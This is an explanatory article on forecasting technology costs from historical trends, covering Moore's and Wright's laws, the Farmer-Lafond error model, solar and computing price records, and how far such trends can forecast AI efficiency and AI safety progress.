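# Forecasting AI efficiency and AI safety progress from historical trends

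## What a trend-based forecast is, and the units it uses

Trend-based forecasting is one way to estimate how cheap or capable a technology will be at a later date. The forecaster collects past prices or performance figures, measures how fast they changed, and extends that change forward. Engineers have done this for aircraft since the 1930s, and energy planners do it for solar panels. Researchers now apply the same approach to the price of running artificial intelligence (AI) models, the compute (amount of calculation) needed to train them and, more tentatively, the methods that keep AI systems from causing harm.

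### Choosing cases and measuring them

A forecaster starts by choosing comparable cases. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across those cases, and it serves as the starting estimate for the new case. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared cost records for 62 technologies. They assumed that the same kind of process generates all the records, with only a few parameters, such as how fast costs fall, differing between technologies. This treats each technology as a draw from a common pool, so someone with ten years of data on solar panels can also use data on chemicals and computer chips to judge how wrong a solar forecast might be.

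The forecast depends heavily on the comparison class. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three energy technologies. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A comparison class of "energy technologies" would therefore support almost any forecast. Farmer and Lafond also excluded technologies whose costs showed no statistically clear fall, so their base rate describes technologies already known to improve. It is unclear whether AI safety methods belong in that group.

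The next step is to measure the improvement rate, the factor by which cost falls or performance rises in a year. This needs a unit that means the same thing at both ends of the record. A kilowatt-hour is a better unit than a television set, since televisions got much better as well as cheaper. But even with kilowatt-hours, a price chart can make safety improvements look like a lack of progress. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, which added to the price of coal and nuclear power.

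### Moore's law and the unit conversions

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of Moore's law leaves out the transistors and keeps the shape of the curve: a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. As a formula,

cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(μ*t*)

where μ is the yearly rate of change, negative when the technology gets cheaper. The unit of μ is the log point, one unit of the natural logarithm. Log points are convenient because they add where factors multiply.

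An improvement of 3x a year is 1.10 log points a year, because the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. It is also 0.48 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, because the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48. A doubling is 0.693 log points, so at this rate it takes 0.693 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

A 10 percent yearly fall is far slower. Cost is multiplied by 0.9 each year, a fall of 0.105 log points, so it halves in 0.693/0.105 = 6.6 years. Solar modules have become cheaper at roughly this pace since 1980.

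| Improvement in a year | Yearly fall in cost | Log points | Orders of magnitude | Time to double performance or halve cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11x | 10% | 0.105 | 0.05 | 6.6 years |
| 1.41x | 29% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2 years |
| 3x | 67% | 1.10 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 10x | 90% | 2.30 | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

Percentages make fast cost declines look more alike than they are. After five years, a fall of 67 percent a year makes a technology 243 times cheaper, while a fall of 90 percent a year makes it 100,000 times cheaper.

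### Stating the error

A forecast also needs an error range, and the range has to widen with distance. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by μ plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Write *K* for the typical size of a yearly shock, and suppose the forecaster estimated μ from *m* yearly changes. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

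*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term inside the bracket comes from future shocks accumulating. The τ²/*m* term comes from estimating μ on limited data, and it grows with the square of the horizon.

For example, in Farmer and Lafond's data the cost of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, fell by 0.45 log points a year with shocks of about 0.38. Over ten years, that trend gives a 90-fold fall. With 36 yearly changes to learn from, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is a factor of 3.9 in either direction. With only five, it is a factor of eight, so a central forecast of 90-fold has a range from about 11-fold to about 720-fold. These errors assume that the size of the shocks is known, which makes the forecast from the short record look more accurate than it is. Price records for AI models go back only a few years, so forecasts from them resemble the five-change case.

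### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of what made aircraft cheaper to build. Wright's law, or the experience curve, ties cost to production instead of the calendar: cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made. As a formula,

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^ω

with ω negative. If ω is −0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent. Wright's own claim was narrower than the law that now carries his name. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he studied better manufacturing of a fixed design and left new designs out.

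The two laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose it grows by *r* log points a year. Under Wright's law, cost changes by ω log points for each log point of production, so it changes by ω*r* log points a year. This rate is constant, so it is Moore's law with μ = ω*r*. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by about 10.6 percent every year. The economist Devendra Sahal made this argument in 1979. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record they had, which explains why the two laws forecast about equally well.

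Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when someone changes the rate of production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, recommend Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts and Wright's law for policy questions, provided that experience really causes the fall in cost. It may not, because a falling price can itself raise demand and so production. Lafond and colleagues also cite work on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially.

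If AI safety progress follows Moore's law, it depends on the date, so doubling the yearly amount of safety work doesn't speed it up. If it follows Wright's law, with cumulative safety work in place of cumulative production, doubling the yearly amount makes progress come sooner. Records in which production rose smoothly over time can't do much to help show which law is right.

### Two other ways to forecast

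Asking experts is the more common method. Experts can consider things that no cost record contains, but their judgement is hard to score and vulnerable to herding and vested interest. Farmer and Lafond cite US nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Savage, Davis and colleagues report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021) that retrospective reviews often find experts seriously overconfident, with the true value falling outside their stated range too often.

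*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) scores expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from various past dates, against costs observed in 2019. Forecasts from models based on Wright's or Moore's law were more accurate than the experts' forecasts, and their ranges included the observed costs more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change in the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. So a trend can underestimate progress when governments and buyers start to push for it, which is some reason not to treat the trend as an upper bound.

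A forecast can also estimate when a trend will reach a physical limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) uses the number of computations per kilowatt-hour, which doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and the paper estimates that the trend would reach this limit within 15 to 60 years. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) considers a nearer limit, that of CMOS, the standard way of making chips. Its central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the microprocessors of the time, which is 7.6 doublings, or twelve years at the 1946–2009 rate.

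A calculation like this shows where a trend must level off, but not how quickly it will get there. The result holds only for the design it assumes, since computers that avoid erasing information could in principle get around Landauer's limit. The method also works only for quantities that physics constrains, such as energy per operation, so it can't be used for the share of attacks that get past a safety filter.

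### Four quantities that people call efficiency

Statements about AI getting cheaper often run together quantities that move at different speeds, and sometimes in opposite directions.

- Hardware price-performance is the calculation speed that a dollar of chips buys.
- Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Better training methods and better data raise it with no change in the chips.
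- Price per use is what a customer pays for a unit of service. The unit may be a token (a fragment of text, roughly a short word) or a completed task.
- Performance at a fixed price is how good a result the same money buys.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) shows how far different measures of AI progress can diverge. It tracks the cost of running AI models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by 5x to 10x a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and sellers cut their margins. To remove both effects, the paper looks only at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because anyone can download and run them, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall is about 3x a year, which the paper attributes to algorithms. Meanwhile, the price of running the best available models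 rose by 3x to 18x a year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning per question. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as the headline scores.

The measured trend also depends on the unit of use. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by 0.51 log points, or about 40 percent, a year from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that follows each model's own list price fell by only 0.07 log points a year over the same months, because most of the decline comes with new models. Zhu's data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell.

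### Measuring progress in safety

A safety technique is a method that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm. There is no agreed formal definition, and the field is broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both assessing risks and building trustworthy systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes testing, alignment (getting models to aim at what their developers want), and interpretability (reading a model's inner workings). A technique can improve by costing less, failing less often, or lowering the chance of catastrophe, and a rate of improvement in one of these does not convert into a rate in another.

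The easiest part of safety progress to measure is the safety tax, or alignment tax, which is the money, compute or performance given up to make a system safe. Suppose a chatbot uses 100 units of compute per answer, and a filter that screens its answers adds 20 percent. If a later version of the filter adds only 2 percent, the overhead has fallen tenfold, but total compute per answer has fallen only 15 percent, from 120 units to 102. That saving might still decide whether a company under competitive pressure leaves the filter on. The tax can also rise again as models get stronger. Some safety problems have a lasting fix that needs little upkeep, while others, like those in computer security, return every time the technology changes.

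Failure rates are closer to what people care about. If a defence lets through 10 attacks in 100 and its successor lets through 1, the successor is a tenfold improvement, or 2.30 log points, on that set of attacks. Attackers will write new attacks, and the improvement may not hold for those. If use of the system also grows tenfold, the number of successful attacks stays the same.

Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to an 11 percent chance over a year, and halving the hazard brings that down to about 6 percent. Gan measures safety knowledge in halvings of hazard, each worth 0.693 log points. But Gan says nobody has measured how productive safety research is in units of hazard, so forecasters have no hazard trend to extend. A trend in test failure rates is a doubtful substitute, since tests cover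 only the failures that someone thought to test for.

Past rates of improvement might set a ceiling on what safety work can achieve, a floor, or neither. If they set a ceiling, we should not expect any safety method to improve faster than the fastest technologies on record, but this requires a reason why the speed of chips or solar panels would limit a quite different kind of work. If they set a floor, safety methods should improve at least as fast as ordinary technologies, which assumes that they resemble solar modules more than nuclear power stations. The answer may also depend on the measure. Past rates may be informative about overhead, which is a cost much like any other, but nearly useless for predicting hazard.

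## Cost records of 66 technologies

Most of the evidence on how well cost trends predict later costs comes from the Performance Curve Database. Béla Nagy and collaborators built it at the Santa Fe Institute by searching research articles, government reports and market studies for yearly costs and production figures. Three studies have tested forecasts on this database or on closely related data. Nagy and colleagues used 62 technologies to compare six forecasting formulas. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, kept 53, and calculated how large a simple trend forecast's errors should be. Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law using 51 technologies. The samples overlap heavily, so agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

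Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) publishes a copy of Farmer and Lafond's series, which cover different periods between 1929 and 2013. Most track the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product. A few track prices, and the series for milk and cars use a measure of performance in place of cost.

### How fast costs fell

The table gives a selection of Farmer and Lafond's estimates. *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, in log points.

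| Technology | Years of data | Improvement rate (log points a year) | Improvement in a year | *K* | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 2.32x | 0.83 | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 0.58 | 1.79x | 0.32 | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 1.65x | 0.24 | 17 months |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.45 | 1.57x | 0.38 | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 1.43x | 0.29 | 23 months |
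| Polyester fibre | 13 | 0.12 | 1.13x | 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 1.11x | 0.15 | 6.9 years |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 0.06 | 1.06x | 0.09 | 12 years |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 0.02 | 1.02x | 0.08 | 35 years |

Of the 53 technologies, those in the first five rows improved by more than 0.3 log points a year, and the other 48 improved by 0.12 or less. Thirty-nine of the 53 are labelled "chemical", which here includes metals such as aluminium, and nearly all of these improved by 0.02 to 0.12 log points a year. The median across all 53 is about 0.07, a rate that halves cost in ten years.

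Someone who treats AI safety methods as ordinary technologies would start from a cost decline of 0.07 log points a year, which halves costs over a decade. If they think the methods resemble computer hardware, they might start from 0.5, which reduces costs roughly 150-fold. The database contains no software or safety methods, so it provides no basis for choosing between these rates.

The cost records also don't give a convincing ceiling on how fast a technology can improve. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3x gain a year to better AI algorithms, which is 1.10 log points and faster than any of the 53. Their record covers less than two years, while the DNA sequencing record covers 13, and extreme rates are more common in short records. Their estimate is still some reason to doubt that 0.84 is the upper limit for any technology.

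The rates are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. Lafond and colleagues had to leave out years without production figures, which shortened the laser diode record from 13 years to 12, and the estimated rate fell from 0.36 to 0.29. For solar modules, they had 41 years of data instead of 34 and estimated a rate of 0.12 instead of 0.10.

### Six formulas compared

Nagy and colleagues wanted to know which formula forecasts cost best. All six relate the logarithm of cost to one or two other quantities. Two of them are Moore's law and Wright's law, and the other four are variations:

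- Lagged Wright's law uses cumulative production up to the year before.
- Goddard's law uses the current year's production, on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale.
- The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen uses both the current year's production and earlier cumulative production.
- Nordhaus's law uses both the date and cumulative production.

They compared the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. For each technology and past year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and recorded the error as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast cost. They dropped Nordhaus's law because it fitted the past well but gave large, erratic errors on later data, a sign of overfitting. The remaining five formulas produced 37,745 errors.

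On average, the square root of the logarithmic error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 for each additional year forecast. Cost forecasts were therefore typically off by a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as scale. But the gap was small, so a good part of the predictability may come from scale alone.

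Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. The accuracy of a forecast for a new technology therefore depends less on the choice of formula than on whether the technology is easy to forecast, like beer, or hard, like DRAM.

### The random-walk model and its error formula

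Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost. This treats any departure from the line as temporary. Their solar forecast shows the drawback: solar costs had risen above the line in the last few years of data, so the forecast included a sudden drop in the first year, back to the line. Farmer and Lafond's random walk instead starts from the latest cost and treats past shocks as permanent. As an equation, it is

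*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

where *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of cost in year *t*, μ is the drift, and *n*(*t*) is that year's shock, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *K*.

A forecaster has to estimate both μ and *K* from the last *m* yearly changes. The estimate of μ is the average of those changes, which equals the latest value of *y* minus the value *m* years earlier, divided by *m*. The values in between cancel out, so one odd year at either end can shift the whole forecast. The estimate of *K*, written *K̂*, is the standard deviation of the same *m* changes.

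The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest *y* plus τ times the estimated drift. Converting this back from logarithms gives the median future cost, and the true cost is equally likely to fall above or below it.

The simple error formula, *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*), assumes that the forecaster knows *K*. Its second term comes from the estimated drift, which has a variance of *K*²/*m* and is multiplied by τ in the forecast. If the forecaster has only the estimate *K̂*, the expected value of (forecast error / *K̂*)² is

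(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The new factor at the front allows for the chance that the recent past was unusually calm. A forecaster with a short record will sometimes see only small shocks by chance, conclude that the technology is steady, and then make an error many times *K̂*. The factor is 2 for five yearly changes, 1.29 for ten and 1.07 for 33. It is infinite for three, so the formula requires at least four.

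The correction is large for short records. In the ten-year DRAM forecast based on five yearly changes, it raises the typical error from a factor of 8 to a factor of 19.

The right-hand side of the formula contains only *m* and τ, so it is the same for every technology. This let Farmer and Lafond divide each error by its own *K̂* and pool the errors across technologies, such as milk and transistors. They needed to pool them because many of their records have only 10 to 20 data points, far too few to test a forecasting method on any one technology.

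### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond first removed near-duplicates from the database and added a few other series, which gave them 66 technologies. They then dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear fall. For the remaining 53, they set *m* at 5, so each forecast used six years of data, and made a forecast from every possible year to every later year on record. This gave 8,212 hindcasts. They limited the main test to horizons of 20 years or less, which left 6,391.

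The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a shock in one year partly carries over into the next. They added a parameter θ for the share that carries over. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at almost every horizon.

One might object that Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the observed forecast errors. They reply that they fitted only one number to more than 6,000 forecasts at 20 horizons, and that possibly no value would have worked. This seems a fair defense of the shape of the error curve, but a weaker one of the width of the error ranges, because averaging θ across the individual records gives only 0.25, a value their own tests rejected. They also think θ probably does differ between technologies.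 Lafond and colleagues later used the averaging method anyway, with θ at 0.23 for Moore's law. Over long horizons, a θ of 0.63 multiplies the expected squared error by about 1.9 compared with θ = 0, and a θ of 0.23 by about 1.4.

Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond raised *m*, the number of years of data behind each forecast, from 4 to 16. They fell about as fast as they should if each technology's true rate stays constant. If rates changed often, forecasts based only on recent years would do better. So a forecaster who has 16 years of data should use all of it.

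At long horizons, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias is small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, the evidence for it is stronger, though few records are long enough to test it. This tendency toward slower progress is weak evidence against treating a past rate as a floor for future progress.

A few of the 53 technologies also supply much of the pool, because the number of possible hindcasts grows with roughly the square of a record's length. Milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 possible hindcasts and about a fifth of the 6,391 in the main test. Milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors and DRAM together supply about half of them. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis weighting each technology equally and found no qualitative change.

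### Does it help to know production?

In their hindcasts, Lafond and colleagues used Wright's law to predict costs from the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. When one law's prediction was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

They explain this by showing that cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production. If yearly production grows by *g* log points a year on average, and that growth varies with standard deviation σ, then the growth of cumulative production varies by only about

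σ × √tanh(*g*/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for small values is close to the value itself. Aluminium is a good example. Growth in yearly output had a standard deviation of 0.256 log points, but growth in cumulative output had one of only 0.040. Each year adds a little to a large existing total, so a boom or a slump hardly changes it. Cumulative production then rises almost as steadily as the calendar, and knowing it adds little to knowing the date.

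Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few cases of uneven production growth to tell Moore's law and Wright's law apart. They suspect that Moore's law would do significantly worse than Wright's over longer periods, partly because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long spans.

The strength of the learning effect is uncertain too. Lafond and colleagues estimate that a doubling of cumulative production cut costs by about 5 percent for wind turbines and 23 percent for solar modules. Their figure for milk works out at 83 percent, which is not a realistic estimate. Records rarely go back to the first unit, so they had to estimate earlier production by dividing the first recorded year's output by its growth rate. Milk output grew by under 1 percent a year, so the estimated starting stock is enormous, and cumulative production hardly grows while the measured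 performance improves. Anyone who applied Wright's law to safety research would have the same difficulty, because the learning rate would depend heavily on how much earlier research they counted.

### Faster technologies are harder to predict

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies which improve faster have larger shocks. Their straight-line fit across the 53 technologies is

*K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

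and it accounts for 87 percent of the variation in *K*. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

We can use this to forecast something that improves 3x a year, a rate close to some estimates for AI. Suppose we have data on ten yearly changes and forecast ten years ahead.

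1. The rate is 1.10 log points a year. Over ten years, the central forecast is a 59,049-fold improvement.
2. The fitted shock size is 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.10, or about 0.855.
3. The error formula gives 9/7 × (10 + 100/10) = 25.7. Its square root is 5.07.
4. The typical error is 0.855 × 5.07 = 4.34 log points, which is a factor of about 76 in either direction.

So the forecast ranges from about 770-fold to about 4.5 million-fold, and the outcome would still fall outside that range fairly often. If the forecast were based on only five yearly changes, which is closer to the number available in AI price records, the typical error would be a factor of about 750.

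These numbers extrapolate beyond the sample, since no technology in it improved by more than 0.84 log points a year and only five improved by more than 0.3. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, *K* = 0.51 × (improvement rate)^0.72, which gives similar results for the slower technologies but rises less steeply. At 3x a year, it gives a *K* of 0.54 and a typical error factor of 16, rather than 76. Autocorrelation raises both factors. With θ at 0.63, 76 becomes roughly 320 and 16 becomes roughly 39. A factor of 76 is therefore only a rough guide to how wide the range should be, and it is better to measure the shocks directly when a real record is available.

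Under the straight-line fit, faster technologies have larger forecast errors, but the errors are slightly smaller relative to expected progress. A technology with the median rate of 0.07 would halve in cost over the same ten years, with a typical error factor of 1.45, compared with 76 for the 3x series. In log points, the typical error is about half of the expected progress for the median technology and about 40 percent for the 3x series. Even if the 3x forecast proved too optimistic by two typical errors, the series would still improve tenfold. So we can be fairly confident that fast technologies will improve a lot, but we have very little idea how much.

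### Checking the 2013 solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices, and their forecast can now be checked against later prices. They started from a 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and used a drift of −0.10, a *K* of 0.15, 33 yearly changes and a θ of 0.63. For 2025, this gives a median of about $0.25 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from about $0.05 to $1.27. They put the chance that the 2030 price would exceed the 2013 price at about 5 percent.

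The actual price varies by source. *China's TOPCon solar cell prices extend four-week slide as rebate concerns ease* (pv magazine, 2025) gives a Chinese export price of $0.088 a watt in November 2025 for modules with TOPCon cells, a type of silicon cell, based on data from the price-reporting agency OPIS. If general prices rose by about 35 percent after 2013, this is about $0.065 in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was then nearly four times the actual price, although the price stayed within the 95 percent range. Prices would have fallen by about 0.21 log points a year since 2013, twice the forecast rate.

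American buyers paid about three times the Chinese and European prices. According to S&P Global (2026), TOPCon modules delivered in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 averaged 34.4 cents a watt, including import duty. That is roughly 25 cents in 2013 dollars, close to the forecast median of 22 cents for 2026. But Farmer and Lafond's series used average selling prices from market research firms and wasn't specific to the United States. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) likewise uses European benchmark prices to extend their series from 2010. The Chinese and European prices are therefore probably the better test, and the trend forecast was too pessimistic compared with them.

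A single week's spot price can be misleading, and the November price came from a weak market in which buyers had already stockpiled cells. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) reports that the price had risen to $0.115 by 20 January 2026, after China moved to end an export tax rebate and cells became more expensive. That is a rise of 0.27 log points in about a month, nearly twice the typical yearly shock in the forecast. The price was $0.109 in late July, according to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). With the same allowance for inflation, that is still about a third of the forecast median for 2026.

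A global average supports the same conclusion. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports that the average module price fell 75 percent from its 2017 level. Even if that took until 2026, the price fell by an average of 0.15 log points a year.

Some of this fall may reflect thinner margins instead of cheaper production. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* (2026) reports that module prices dropped steeply between 2022 and 2025, then levelled off as China's solar industry association planned production cuts. If manufacturers were selling below cost, their costs would have fallen more slowly than their prices.

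Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems, which is closer to what users pay for. From data up to 2009, they expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11), which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. PV Tech reports a 2025 average of 4.4 cents, after a slight rise over the year. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different kinds of system and use dollars of different years, but it suggests that the cost of solar electricity fell no faster than its trend, while the cost of modules fell much faster than theirs. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of the other parts of a solar power system has fallen more slowly.

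The same could happen with safety methods. A filter might very quickly become cheap to run while the cost of testing it, or handling the cases it flags, barely changes.

Solar prices stayed within the 95 percent range, but this is weak evidence about whether such ranges hold 95 percent of the time. It is one case, and the range was 25-fold wide, so only an extraordinary change in prices would have fallen outside it. The 6,391 hindcasts are much better evidence.

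### Which technologies got into the database

The most serious doubt about all three studies concerns how the technologies were chosen. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find with a consistent unit and at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data. Farmer and Lafond also say they chose mainly by availability. A technology that stalled early and left the market is unlikely to have ten years of published costs. Researchers also tend to collect cost records for products whose costs are falling, because these illustrate experience curves well. Lafond and colleagues think early work on experience curves had this problem, and that its usual finding of a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling almost surely resulted from sample bias.

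Farmer and Lafond then removed the 13 technologies without a clear fall in cost, which include crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Including them lowers the median rate of decline only from about 0.07 to 0.06 log points a year. But they make up one in five of the original 66, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether a new technology will be like them. Failing the test also doesn't prove that a technology didn't get cheaper. The cost of Brazilian ethanol fell by 0.05 log points a year over 25 years, but the shocks were so large that the fall could have been due to chance.

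Farmer and Lafond applied this test to each technology's full record, but a hindcast should use only what a forecaster could have known at the time. If a technology's cost fell for ten years and then climbed back, the test would tend to exclude it, along with the failed forecasts made while its cost was falling. This probably makes the hindcasts look somewhat better than forecasts made without hindsight. The effect may be small, because technologies with flat costs can be easy to forecast. Refined cane sugar, one of the 13 excluded technologies, was among the best-forecast in Nagy and colleagues' study, which did not apply such a test.

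Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group and end by that year, just before the oil price rises of the 1970s. Since many of these chemicals are made from oil and gas, their costs may well have stopped falling soon afterwards, and the hindcasts can't include those years.

Nagy and colleagues reply that with many independent datasets, biases should be random and partly cancel out. This argument applies to measurement errors but not to a bias that pushes every series the same way, as a preference for successful technologies would. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual technologies. But a random half of a biased sample has the same bias, so this test can't show what the missing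 technologies would have done. Farmer and Lafond also argue that their data make forecasting look harder than it is, because some products changed in quality and some series mix costs with prices. That is a good point about accuracy, but it doesn't address the missing technologies.

Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset probably has a "strong sample bias", which limits how far the results apply elsewhere. They write that they know of no database with suitable cost data for all products.

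*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gets around this by using patent data instead of published cost records. It estimates yearly improvement rates for nearly every technology that can be defined, including those that nobody kept a cost series for. But these rates are estimates, not direct measurements of cost, and the method is of limited use for work that researchers publish openly and never patent, which includes much of AI safety.

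For a new technology picked without hindsight, the chance of no clear improvement is therefore probably higher than the one in five that the 66 records suggest.

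## Computer hardware

Most technologies have reliable cost records for only a few decades, but economists have reconstructed the cost of computing back to when clerks did it by hand. Computing is also unusual in having a physical limit that researchers can estimate.

### The cost of computing since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from the abacus and mechanical adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds. The cost of a unit includes the price of the machine, spread over its life, and the cost of running it.

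Nordhaus compared early machines by how fast they could add and modern ones by how fast they ran benchmark programs such as physics simulations, so errors could have built up where he joined one measure to the next. To check, a colleague timed an ordinary PC on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The joined series gave 410 billion, which is close for so long a span.

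The cost of a calculation fell about seven trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the fall came after 1944. These are Nordhaus's estimates for each period, after inflation:

| Period | Log points a year | Improvement in a year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.01 | 1.01x | About a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 1.57x | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 1.53x | 20 months |
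| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 1.44x | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 1.24x | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 2.10x | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 1.84x | 14 months |

A forecaster in 1944 with almost a century of data would have expected hardly any progress, but progress then sped up. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the previous ten years would have expected costs to fall about ninefold by 1995, but they fell about 1,700-fold. In 1975, progress instead slowed to below its past rate, although the statistical evidence for that slowdown is weaker and Nordhaus could not explain it.

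The rate also depends on what counts as a computer. The US government's price index for computers fell by 0.23 log points a year between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure fell by about 0.51. Over 35 years, the first rate gives a 3,000-fold fall and the second a 50 million-fold fall. Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. Official statisticians priced the features of a computer, such as its memory, instead of the tasks it could do. Buyers also pay for much besides calculation. In 2005, for example, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor. He considers the second reason more important, but in his worked example, leaving out the extra parts changes the yearly decline only from 45 to 48 percent.

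### Energy per calculation, and the slowdown

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, combined Nordhaus's performance figures with measurements of how much power computers drew at full load. They found that calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum tube era and every 1.52 years in the personal computer era.

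Energy use and cost fell together because engineers made transistors smaller, which made each one cheaper and faster. Engineers also had to cut each transistor's power use, since packing more of them into the same area would otherwise have produced too much heat. Designers already had a reason to save power in the tube era, when heat made machines unreliable.

Koomey and his co-authors expected the trend to continue and thought faster improvement was achievable, but progress had already slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reports that he went back to the 2011 data and found that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. He links this to the end of Dennard scaling, in which shrinking a transistor lowered its voltage and current enough to keep the heat per unit of area constant. The 1.57-year doubling time was an accurate average over 63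 years but a poor forecast for the next ten, because it gives an 83-fold gain over a decade, while a 2.6-year doubling time gives a 14-fold gain.

The fall in computing prices seems to have slowed too. Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that the same drop had come to take about twelve. This means that growth in computing per dollar slowed from 1.78x a year to 1.21x. She used a public collection of benchmark results and the theoretical speeds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

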